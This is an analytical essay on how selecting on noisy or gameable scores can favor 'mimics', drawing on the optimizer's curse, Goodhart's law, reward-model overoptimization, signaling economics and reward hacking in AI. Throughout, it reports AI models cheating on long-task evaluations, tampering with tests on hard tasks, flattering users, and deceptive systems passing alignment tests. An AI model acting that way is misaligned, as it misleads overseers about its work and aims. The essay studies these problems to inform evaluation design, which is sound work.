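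METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. An evaluator who ranked models by that figure would mostly be rewarding success at cheating.

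These figures describe attempts rather than models. They show how much can be gained from a grader's errors, but some of the cheating may be habit rather than mimicry, and we can't tell from them what a sincere model of equal ability would have scored. Rogero reports that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions. If so, data from ordinary tasks would underestimate how much cheating there is among the highest scores on difficult ones. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. They generally do on some benchmarks, but they cheat less on another.

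It is also unclear how strict a cut-off training applies. According to *The behavioral selection model*, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using some forms of cheating that would have earned more reward, because they never happened to try them. A result about what happens as the cut-off rises without limit may have little bearing on a process that stops well short of that.

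Statistics for the whole pool aren't enough to determine whether a stricter cut-off selects more convincing mimics. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a true value. Even when the two correlated at 0.8, which would be an extraordinarily high validity for a hiring test, repeated selection could leave deceptive beliefs established throughout the population.

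Averages can mislead in the other direction as well. In a nationwide recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, found that advertising career opportunities attracted applicants who were on average less motivated to help others. But this was true only among the less talented. The additional applicants who got the jobs were more talented than those they displaced and just as eager to help, and they performed better at work. Someone who looked only at the average applicant would have predicted the opposite. (The advertisement changed who applied, so this wasn't a fixed pool, but the gap between the average applicant and the people hired is the same kind of gap.)

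The argument about mimics therefore holds only if the pass rate of mimics falls proportionally more slowly than that of sincere systems as the cut-off rises through the range the evaluator uses. This is an empirical claim about the tails of the two score distributions. It doesn't follow from mimics scoring higher on average, or from the evaluator making errors that mimics can exploit.

Testing this premise directly would be hard even for a researcher who knew which candidates were mimics. In the worked example, only about six in 1,000 mimics score above 3, and a sample of 1,000 could easily contain three or ten by chance. Fitting a bell curve to everyone's scores would give a more precise estimate, but it assumes the shape of the tail, which is in dispute.

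## Extreme selection on a noisy score and the optimizer's curse

An evaluator who picks the highest scorer should expect the pick to be worse than its score, even if the pool contains no mimics. Suppose a firm gives a work trial to three equally good applicants, and the trial is as likely to overrate each of them as to underrate them. Each applicant's score is right on average, but the firm hires whoever scored highest, and that is usually someone the trial overrated.

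In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. They found that if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner among three equal candidates looks on average 0.85 points better than she is, and the winner among ten looks 1.54 points better.

The candidates don't have to be equal. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Let Ann have the highest score and Bea the highest true value. The firm overestimates Ann by her score minus her true value. Replacing Ann's true value with Bea's, which is at least as high, cannot increase this difference. Replacing Ann's score with Bea's, which is no higher, cannot increase it either. The result is Bea's score minus her true value, which averages zero because each score is unbiased. The average overestimate of Ann is therefore zero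 or more.

The overestimate shrinks as the candidates become easier to tell apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) fixes a mistake in their simulation of three options with equally spaced true values. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error, the evaluator chooses the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, instead of the 0.22 first reported. If the spacing is twice as wide, the evaluator chooses the best option 92% of the time, and the average overestimate is still 0.21.

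Errors that all candidates share don't contribute to the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each of which the evaluator is equally likely to overrate or underrate by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the evaluator overrates at least one option 75% of the time. If the errors always match, as when an interviewer's mood affects every interview that day, the evaluator overrates both options half the time and underrates both half the time, so the average overestimate is zero.

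The optimizer's curse leads evaluators to expect too much from the option they choose. That option may still be the best one available, as *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out. Gelman also notes that the curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

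### How much of a high score is real

Candidates usually differ in quality, so a high score reflects both quality and error. As before, let the score be s = q + e, where q is true quality and e is the evaluator's error. Suppose q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since they vary equally, on average half of any score is quality and half is error.

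| Number of candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Average overestimate | Average quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

A firm that screens 1,000 people hires a much better employee than a firm that screens ten, but it also overestimates its hire by twice as much. Harder selection improves the result here while making the score a less accurate measure of it.

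If the firm gave the winner of the 1,000 a second, independent trial, she would score about 2.3 on average, half her first score. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens because her quality stays the same but her luck in the first trial doesn't carry over. A mimic who stopped trying once hired would show a similar drop, so an employer can't conclude from a disappointing first year that the new employee was pretending. Developers face the same ambiguity when a model that came first in their tests does worse in use.

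In general, if both quality and error follow normal distributions and the error averages zero,

expected quality = m + (s − m) × Var(q) / [Var(q) + Var(e)]

where m is the average quality in the pool and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error has twice the standard deviation of quality, the fraction falls from a half to a fifth. The winner among 1,000 candidates then scores 7.2 on average but has a quality of only about 1.4.

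### Errors with long tails

This formula always gives a higher expected quality for a higher score, but that result depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Fewer than 1% of normally distributed values above four standard deviations are also above five. A high score is therefore much more likely to come from two fairly large components than from one enormous one, and a score of 8 usually comes from a quality near 4 and an error near 4.

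*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, considers errors with a heavy tail, meaning one that falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. Enormous errors are then much more common, and an extreme score is most likely to come from an ordinary candidate with one enormous error. In the next table, quality is still normally distributed, and the errors follow either the same normal distribution as before or a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1.

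| Fraction of candidates accepted | Average quality, normal error | Average quality, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| 11% | 1.19 | 0.38 |
| 6.5% | 1.38 | 0.21 |
| 3.2% | 1.59 | 0.10 |
| 0.32% | 2.14 | 0.01 |

With Cauchy errors, moderate selection helps, but strict selection undoes the benefit. A firm that hired only the top 0.32% of scorers would do barely better than one that hired at random.

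The hazard rate from the previous section explains the reversal. When quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error is independent of it, the average quality of the candidates who pass equals the hazard rate of the scores at the cut-off. As the cut-off rises, this hazard rate keeps rising if the errors are normal, but eventually falls towards zero if they are Cauchy.

Thomas and Kwa's general result is that the average quality of those selected falls back to the average of the whole pool as the cut-off rises, if the error is independent of quality and has a heavy tail that is sufficiently heavier than quality's. If the error's tail is instead thinner than exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. Heavy tails can also help the evaluator, because when quality has the much heavier tail, as it might if a few research proposals were worth thousands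 of ordinary ones, an extreme score is almost entirely due to quality.

A developer might try to prevent the bad case by penalizing a model for departing from its original behavior. The usual penalty is based on KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the changed model gives its ordinary answers almost all the time, but with probability c/t gives an answer that scores above some very high level t. This raises its average score by at least about c. As t increases, such answers become rarer and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The average score can therefore be arbitrarily high while the model is no more useful than before. The proof shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues doubt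 that training would usually find them. They cannot exist if the grader has a maximum score.

### Regressional, extremal and adversarial errors

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates the several mechanisms this saying covers. The case discussed so far is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error. The paper regards this as unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the extremes.

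Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. An instrument might read wind speed accurately in ordinary weather but too low in a hurricane. Or a firm might learn from typical applicants that longer answers are more thoughtful, then find that the longest answers are padding. In these cases the error is not independent noise, because its size and direction depend on how extreme the candidate is.

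Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from the evaluator's. Suppose a firm's software overrates résumés that contain certain phrases, and a college pays a recruiter to place its graduates. The recruiter adds the phrases to the graduates' résumés, and the firm's own screening then favors them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the evaluator's measure is the evaluator's goal plus an error X, and the agent promotes options for which the product of X and the agent's own goal is large. If X averages zero, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all options. Among the options that the evaluator selects, the correlation is positive because these options tend to have a large X, so the evaluator's selection serves the agent.

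They also describe a causal variant, in which intervening on a measure breaks its link with the goal. For example, coaching students in general test-taking skills can weaken the relationship between their scores on two tests.

The distinction matters for the heavy-tail theorems, which assume that error is independent of quality. A reviewer whose comments were published with Thomas and Kwa's essay objects that the most worrying errors violate this assumption. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of smiling dolls. Similarly, an expert who judges ordinary research proposals well may still misjudge one designed to manipulate her. Thomas and Kwa concede that error and quality aren't independent in practice. They expect ambitious plans to vary more in value and be harder to evaluate, though they note that some excellent work, such as a formal proof,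 is easy to check.

### What happens when models train against a learned grader

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study from OpenAI, measured these effects in language models. The graders were reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human judgments were too expensive, so one large reward model stood in for people, and its score, called the gold score, counted as true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgments and optimized language models to score well on them.

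The gold score rose at first. With further optimization it fell, although the grader's score kept rising. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the grader picks one. For this they found

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the grader. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at α/β. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger graders and more training data gave higher gold scores, but graders trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

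Regression to the mean can't produce this decline. With normal distributions and independent error, expected quality always rises with the score, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else was involved. Kwa and colleagues tested one possible explanation, heavy-tailed error, on two openly available reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked roughly normal, one was ambiguous, and they found no enormous scores in the search. Light-tailed error shouldn't cause a decline either if it is independent of quality, so they think the error most likely depends on quality, perhaps because the features that earn undeserved points also make answers worse. They note that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

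Dependence between quality and error can undermine selection even if the evaluator is unbiased about every candidate. Suppose, in an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, that quality follows a standard normal distribution. The evaluator judges candidates outside the range from −1 to 1 perfectly, but judges the mediocre candidates inside it with a normal error whose standard deviation is 2. An excellent candidate scores above 6 only if her quality is above 6, which happens about once in a billion. A mediocre candidate needs only a large error in her favor, which is far more common. Nearly all scores above 6 therefore belong to mediocre candidates, and no cut-off can raise the average quality of those selected much above 1.

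*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) later found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate grader. GPT-4 judged quality, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, which such training often exaggerates, changed the trade-off but didn't stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

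The 2022 study left open exactly how the limit depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the allowed KL divergence. Their argument resembles the table of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. An answer that appears in no comparison is, as far as anyone can tell, average. Training can therefore do no better than find the best answer among those compared, and the expected maximum of N normal draws grows only about as fast as √log N.

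The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. If the formula holds more widely, a developer who wanted to double the gain that the data can support would have to raise the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

### Shrinking the estimates

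Smith and Winkler's remedy starts before the evaluator looks at any scores. The evaluator writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the candidates' true quality, and an estimate of how accurate the scores are. The evaluator then uses Bayes' rule to turn each score into an expected quality, and picks the candidate with the highest expected quality. In the example with equal variances, this means halving every score. The winner among 1,000 goes from 4.6 to 2.3, which is the winner's average true quality, so the evaluator is no longer disappointed on average.

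Halving every score doesn't change who comes first, so shrinking the scores changes the choice only if some are more reliable than others. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that reads 50. The labels on the other nine are very noisy, and the highest reads 60. Each of those nine holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 60 is the wrong choice. Shrinking the noisy labels enough would put the reliably labeled box first.

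This looks promising as a defense against mimics, whose scores are less reliable evidence of quality than those of sincere candidates. But the evaluator would have to know how common mimics are and how much they gain. Suppose again that quality and error have equal variances, and that mimics add three points to their scores. A sincere employee is worth her quality to the firm, while a mimic will embezzle and so is worth −20. If one applicant in 10,000 is a mimic, an applicant who scores 5 has about a 2% chance of being one, and hiring her is worth 2.1 on average. If one in 100 is a mimic, the chance rises to 66% and the expected value falls to −12.3. Whether the firm should hire an applicant with this score therefore depends on how common mimics are.

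Past outcomes can correct a bad prior if the firm observes them. An employer that has often seen high scorers disappoint will learn how far to shrink high scores. But embezzlers who are never caught are recorded as successful hires, so mimics look rarer in the records than they are. Ben-Haim asks, about the Bayesian remedy in general, where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Records of past outcomes might supply them, but concealed mimics distort those records.

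Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, adds that Bayesian guarantees usually assume that one of the hypotheses being considered is true. An evaluator who has never thought of a particular way to cheat gives it no probability, and more scores won't change that. Demski thinks learning from past mistakes deals fairly well with regressional error, because an evaluator can notice that estimates keep coming out too high. It helps less with extremal error, because the evaluator has seen few extreme cases. *AISC team report*, a 2023 account of a project on the same problem, argues that optimization tends to move away from actions that designers have a lot of data about, so the prior matters most where they have the least reason to trust it.

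### When the curse favors mimics

The optimizer's curse occurs even when no candidate is deceptive, and it doesn't by itself make the winner more likely to be a mimic. Suppose 10% of the candidates in the first table are mimics, but their quality and the evaluator's errors about them follow the same distributions as everyone else's. The winner is then a mimic 10% of the time, whether there are ten candidates or 1,000, even though the overestimate of the winner's quality doubles. If a developer finds that the best-scoring model is worse than its score suggested, this shows that the grader makes errors, but it isn't evidence that the model exploits them.

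The share can rise only if mimicry changes the distribution of scores, and for that mimics must be able to produce some of the error at will. An interviewer's headache isn't something an applicant can plan for, but her weakness for flattery is. We can write the score as

s = q + luck + f

where f is the part of the error that a candidate can bring about by knowing the evaluator. Among sincere candidates f is zero, or at least they don't aim at it. If mimics gain a fixed amount and the scores are otherwise normal with equal spreads, the earlier calculation for fixed pools applies, and stricter selection raises their share.

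A large f can also come from habit, as when a model pads its answers because padding has scored well. The rise and fall in the gold score is therefore weak evidence about mimics. If the decline had come from models outwitting the grader, more capable models might have exploited it more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found almost the same gap between the grader's score and the gold score. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for models that can reason about how developers grade them. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose that models' exploitation of flawed rewards escalates as they become more capable, from surface features such as length to deliberate manipulation of the grader. Only the later stages would count as mimicry.

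Making a test more reliable can increase the share of mimics among those hired, because it reduces luck without reducing f. Suppose 10% of applicants are mimics, flattery adds one point to a mimic's score, and the firm hires the top 1%. With one interviewer, whose luck term has a standard deviation of 1, about 39% of those hired are mimics. If the firm instead averages the scores of three interviewers who all like flattery, their moods partly cancel out but the extra point remains. That point counts for more when there is less luck in the scores, so the share of mimics rises to about 48%. The average quality of those hired also rises, from 1.8 to 2.1, so the change benefits the firm unless mimics do harm that q leaves out.

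## How higher stakes change what behavior reveals

In the example of the three interviewers, flattery added one point to a mimic's score whatever the job was worth. But real applicants work harder at flattery when they have more to gain, so higher stakes can change what the employer should infer from a good score, even if the test, the applicants and the number of places stay the same.

### Natural action and gaming ability

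*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes people who differ in their natural actions and their gaming ability. A person's natural action is what she would do if she had nothing to gain by impressing anyone. Her gaming ability is how easily she can improve on that action when someone is judging her. As the stakes rise, her behavior reveals more about her gaming ability and less about her natural action.

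A later paper has a simple version of the model. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, write the score that the evaluator sees as

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the candidate's natural action and γ is her gaming ability. The weight β is how much better the evaluator treats her for each extra point, for example in pay. The parameter m is the same for all candidates and reflects how easy the score is to manipulate or how much they care about the result. The stakes rise with both m and β.

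The formula follows from a candidate weighing gains against losses. If she adds b points to her natural score, she gains βb in better treatment and loses b²/(2mγ). Each further point adds a larger loss than the last, so she stops when the next point's loss would equal its gain, at b = mβγ.

Suppose that m = 1 and that η and γ are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The natural action then accounts for 1/(1 + β²) of the variation in scores.

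| Weight on the score (β) | Variation due to natural action | Variation due to gaming ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 20% | 80% |

Although the candidates' natural actions are the same in every row, their ranking by score mostly reflects natural action at the lowest weight and skill at gaming at the highest.

Gaming does this damage only because candidates differ in how much of it they do. If they all had the same γ, each would add the same number of points, and the evaluator could subtract them. A test on which everyone exaggerates equally can still rank people correctly, unless many of them reach the maximum score.

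The damage also depends on who is good at gaming. Frankel and Kartik expect students with better schooling to have better test coaching too, so a high score on a college admissions test is a good sign whether it comes from schooling or coaching. Among online sellers the relationship may be reversed, since those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If the correlation between η and γ is −0.5 and both have a variance of 1, the formula implies that scores stop predicting quality when mβ reaches 2, and that above 2, higher scores predict lower quality.

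In Frankel and Kartik's model, γ varies continuously across candidates and can represent willingness to game as well as skill at it. A two-type version sets γ to 0 for sincere candidates, who never game, and to 1 for mimics. Suppose 10% of applicants are mimics, natural actions follow the same standard normal distribution in both groups, and the firm always hires the top 10% of scorers. Mimics make up 20% of those hired when mβ is 0.5, 33% when it is 1, and 61% when it is 2. Higher stakes alone can therefore make mimics a majority of those hired, even though the firm hires the same share of applicants.

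The firm might not notice. At the highest of these stakes, the score still correlates at 0.86 with the natural action across all applicants, because 90% of them aren't gaming it.

### Relying on the score less than looks best

An evaluator who discovers that candidates are gaming a test will probably give it less weight. Suppose a firm first tries out a test on volunteers who have nothing to gain. Their scores equal their natural actions, so the firm sets the weight, β, to 1. Real applicants then game the test, and in the firm's new data an extra point of score predicts only half a point of natural action. The firm cuts the weight to 0.5. Applicants then game less, an extra point predicts 0.8 of a point, and the firm raises the weight again. With the same numbers as in the table, these adjustments settle at a fixed point of about 0.68, where the weight is the best one for the data it produces.

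Frankel and Kartik prove that the firm should go lower, to about 0.59 in this example. With the fixed-point weight, the average squared error in the firm's judgments is about 0.32, on a scale where ignoring the test gives an error of 1. With the lower weight, the error is about 0.29. (A firm that kept taking scores at face value would do no better than one that ignored them.)

At the fixed point, the weight is the best one for the existing data, and small departures from a best choice do little harm, so lowering the weight slightly barely hurts the firm. But a lower weight also makes gaming less worthwhile, which improves the data, and this benefit is larger than the harm.

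The firm has to commit to the lower weight in advance. Once applicants have responded to a weight of 0.59, an extra point of score predicts 0.74 points of natural action, so the firm will be tempted to weight the score more heavily. If applicants expect it to do so, they will game more from the start.

Competition makes such restraint difficult. One college among hundreds can't change how much students cram for an admissions test, so it loses accuracy if it alone gives the test less weight. Frankel and Kartik extrapolate that admissions will be less accurate in a more competitive college sector. In their 2019 paper, they also find that showing people's behavior to additional observers can make it less informative for the existing ones. An applicant may answer a questionnaire fairly frankly if one firm will read it, but not if fifty will.

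The advice to hold back can reverse if the evaluator values gaming ability for its own sake. A firm hiring a salesperson may want someone who can work out what a stranger likes to hear. In the example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the firm is looking for, it should give the score more weight than looks best afterwards. The advice can also reverse if the evaluator wants the extra effort itself. A teacher, for example, might care more about getting students to study than about ranking them.

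### When high stakes separate the types completely

High stakes can also make behavior more informative. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagines an employer who can't tell apart two groups of workers, one that produces 1 and one that produces 2. In his example education makes nobody more productive, but y units of it cost the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2.

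The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. This raise isn't worth the education for less productive workers if y* is above 1, but it is for more productive workers if y* is below 2. Setting y* at 1.5 therefore separates the groups perfectly. The less productive workers know how to get the higher wage, but imitating the others would cost them more than the extra pay.

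Economists call this condition single crossing. It holds when an additional unit of the rewarded behavior is always easier for better types. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their result fails under it. There is then an equilibrium in which the evaluator learns each candidate's type exactly, so she can't become more accurate by relying on the score less.

Spence's example also shows how the stakes and the bar have to move together. If the difference in pay is S instead of 1, the bar separates the groups when

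S < y* < 2S

When the bar is 1.5, only the better workers clear it if the pay difference is 1, everyone clears it if the difference is 2, and no one does if it is 0.6. In this model, an employer who raises the stakes can therefore keep out imitators by raising the bar in proportion. But the better workers then have to spend more to prove their ability. If the pay difference is 10, each has to spend more than 5, and Spence notes that raising the bar further hurts them without affecting the other group.

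### Is good behavior cheaper for those who share the aim?

Whether Spence's model applies to mimics depends partly on the test. A week of repetitive work is easy for someone who enjoys it and miserable for someone who dreads it, and Spence counts misery and time as costs. But ticking the box next to "I enjoy repetitive work" is equally easy for both. Spence points out that if the costs don't differ in the right direction, everyone responds to the offered wages the same way and the employer learns nothing.

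A test may also separate people on one quality but not another. Spence says in a footnote that the cost of a signal can be related to one kind of productive ability but not to others. A difficult coding exercise takes less effort for a good programmer than for a bad one, but it may take no more effort for a good programmer who plans to steal from the firm than for an honest one.

The condition can even hold in reverse where the evaluator makes mistakes. The employee who padded a report because the boss rewarded length found the extra ten pages easy to write, but a colleague who cares about clear reports would have found it painful to add them. So sincere candidates could find it easier than mimics to earn points over most of the range of scores, but harder to earn the last few, which require doing something they disapprove of.

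Sincere applicants and mimics may differ in what they gain from the job as well as in their costs. Suppose that sincere applicants have the lower costs in Spence's example, but that mimics plan to embezzle, which makes the job worth 3S to them and only S to everyone else. Sincere applicants will clear any bar below 2S, and embezzlers will clear any bar below 3S. Any bar that admits sincere applicants therefore also admits embezzlers, and a bar between 2S and 3S admits only embezzlers. A mimic who plans to leave after a month, however, gains less from the job than a sincere applicant, so a long and tedious trial may deter her. High stakes are thus most dangerous with mimics that want something large and lasting from being selected, which describes schemers better than systems that care only about the next score.

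Honest candidates can sometimes prove themselves without giving anything up. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, constructed cases in which signals are honest and require no sacrifice from the sender, even though the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. This can happen when only liars are penalized. An applicant who truthfully claims a degree loses nothing, while a liar loses the job if the firm calls the university. This works only for claims that somebody can check, and a candidate's aims are much harder to check than her degree.

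### Honest types, imitators and the cost of checking

In all these models, people's types are fixed before anyone judges them. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks which types would survive if success determined people's tastes. A person who blushes when she lies will sometimes embarrass herself, but people who know she blushes will prefer her as a partner in deals that depend on trust. A conscience can therefore help a person succeed if others can detect it.

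In Frank's model, honest types and imitators coexist because people can't always tell them apart, and the proportions depend on the cost of scrutiny. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* illustrates this with a thought experiment. If every cheat were born with a letter D on the forehead, cheats could deal only with each other and would die out. They survive because investigating every business partner is costly, and their numbers grow as that cost rises.

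The share of imitators in a population can depend on the fee for checking partners. Suppose two honest partners earn 10 each from a venture, and an honest person whose partner is an imitator earns nothing. For a fee of 1, she can check partners and be sure of finding an honest one, which leaves her with 9. Without checking, she earns on average 10 times the share of honest people in the population, so she checks if more than 10% of people are imitators. When the share is below 10%, nobody checks and it grows. Once it passes 10%, honest people check and pair with each other, which leaves imitators with other imitators, and their share falls. The population settles at about 10% imitators. With a fee of 3, it settles at about 30%.

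Higher stakes reduce the share of imitators here. If the venture earns 100 and the fee is still 1, checking is worth the fee as soon as more than 1% of people are imitators. The honest partner can buy better evidence, and buys more of it when she has more to lose, whereas Frankel and Kartik's evaluator can only change how much weight she gives to a fixed kind of evidence.

Imitators can also respond to higher stakes. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* reports that Frank argued in 1988 that investment in scrutiny should rise with the losses that cheats cause, and adds that a similar argument applies to investment in manipulation. The resulting arms race may end in a standoff or give one side an advantage. In the example, if more elaborate disguises raised the fee from 1 to 10 while the venture's value rose from 10 to 100, the share of imitators would stay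 at 10%. And if no amount of money buys reliable evidence about a partner's aims, high stakes give people a reason to check but don't help them identify imitators.

### Gaming and real improvement

Incentives can also make people better at what the evaluator cares about. A student who finds out that a test will cover algebra might steal the answers or might study algebra. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as socially undesirable behavior that gets people outcomes they don't deserve. This definition excludes people who use knowledge of the rules to become better qualified or to avoid an unjustified rejection.

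Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, model a candidate's choice between manipulation and improvement. In their model, manipulation raises only her score, while improvement also makes her qualified. They assume that improvement takes more effort but tends to raise the score further.

Suppose a candidate has 55 points and values being accepted at 1. Cheating takes effort equivalent to 0.1 and adds anything from 0 to 10 points with equal probability, while studying takes 0.3 and adds anything from 10 to 20. If the threshold is 56, cheating succeeds 90% of the time, for a net gain of 0.8, and studying always succeeds, for a net gain of 0.7, so she cheats. If the threshold is 60, cheating succeeds only half the time, its net gain drops to 0.4, and she studies. If the threshold is above 75, neither can get her in, and she gives up. Higher stakes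 can have the same effect as a higher threshold. With the threshold at 56 and acceptance worth 3 instead of 1, she prefers to study, because the 10% risk of failing if she cheats is now an expected loss of 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 of extra effort that studying takes.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates gaming sets stricter thresholds than one that doesn't, which encourages candidates to improve. The firm sets these thresholds purely in its own interest. It also leaves room for some manipulation by qualified people whose scores would otherwise fall just short, since it wants to accept them.

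The result depends on the assumption that honest effort raises scores further than cheating does. The analysis also covers the opposite case if one swaps the two labels, and a stricter threshold then encourages cheating. Both cases occur in AI training. On an ordinary programming task, writing correct code may be the surest way to pass. On a task that is too hard for the model, or that has no honest solution, tampering with the tests may be the only way to pass, which would fit the cheating that Rogero reports on harder tasks.

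Improvement in this model also concerns ability, such as the ability to repay a loan. A mimic who studies hard becomes more competent but is still a mimic. Incentives to improve therefore solve the evaluator's problem only if she needs competent work and doesn't also need to know what the candidate will do with the job.

### Effort on what the evaluator doesn't measure

A candidate with limited time also has to decide which parts of the job to do well. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies an established economic model of this problem to AI systems. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

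They assume that the quality of a system's work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system's effort responds to the evaluation, and that effort is limited. A further parameter, λ, which they call the alignment gap, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the system's behavior, as opposed to the developer's real objective. The system acts as if each dimension had the weight

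λr + (1 − λ)w

where w is the dimension's importance to the developer and r is its weight in the evaluation. For dimensions that the evaluation misses, r is zero. They prove that whenever λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the system's work is worse overall than it could be, and the system never puts more effort into an unmeasured dimension than the developer would want. In the standard case it puts in less.

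Suppose the developer of a coding system cares equally about whether a program passes its tests and whether other people can maintain it, but measures only the tests. Let quality in each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it, and let w be 1 for both dimensions and r be 1 for the tests. If λ is 0, the system divides its effort equally. If λ is 0.5, it spends 80% on passing tests, and if λ is 0.9, it spends 99%. If the developer raises the stakes by tripling r, a system with a λ of 0.5 increases its share of effort on tests from 80% to 94%. A system with a λ of 0 wouldn't react, because it is already doing what the developer wants.

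Wang and Huang use the same formula to explain why models flatter users. If human raters can't easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant error, the evaluation gives too much weight to pleasing the user relative to accuracy, and the system overinvests in pleasing the user.

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as inevitable and hope that no alignment researcher would deny their assumptions, but two steps in their argument are open to question. The first is that λ is above zero. They argue that a system whose behavior didn't respond to evaluation couldn't be trained at all. But training might work by giving the system the developer's aims, and the system would then have no reason to follow the evaluation where it differs from those aims. The dispute about mimics is over whether training does this, so a positive λ can't be assumed.

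The theorem's treatment of what an evaluation misses is also questionable. It requires some dimensions to have no effect on the score, but measuring fewer things than matter doesn't by itself distort effort, because a single measure can depend on many things. For example, a racing car's lap time depends on the engine, the tires and the driver, so a team that cares only about speed can safely aim for it.

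The theorem also doesn't predict how common mimics will be. It describes one system with mixed motives and a fixed λ, and Wang and Huang require only that the system behave as if it had those motives. A system that habitually neglects whatever training never rewarded would meet that requirement. They suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, which would help distinguish a mimic from a system with this habit.

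They also argue that the problem grows as systems get more tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Each tool can be used well or badly, and so can each pair of tools that work together. If every pair interacts, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and a hundred create at least 5,050. An evaluator who checks five dimensions per tool would cover up to 91% of them with ten tools and up to 10% with a hundred. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools. This assumes every interaction needs its own check. A test of whether the finished product works could cover many interactions at once, though it would miss any failure that doesn't show in the product.

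## Whether more selective employers hire more fakers

Psychologists have counted the fakers among the highest scorers on personality tests, where a false answer takes no more effort than a true one. They usually give a large group the same test, decide which members faked, rank everyone by score and count the fakers above various cut-offs. Because the pool stays fixed and no employer changes its standards, these studies test the effect of a stricter cut-off but not the effects of higher stakes or more training.

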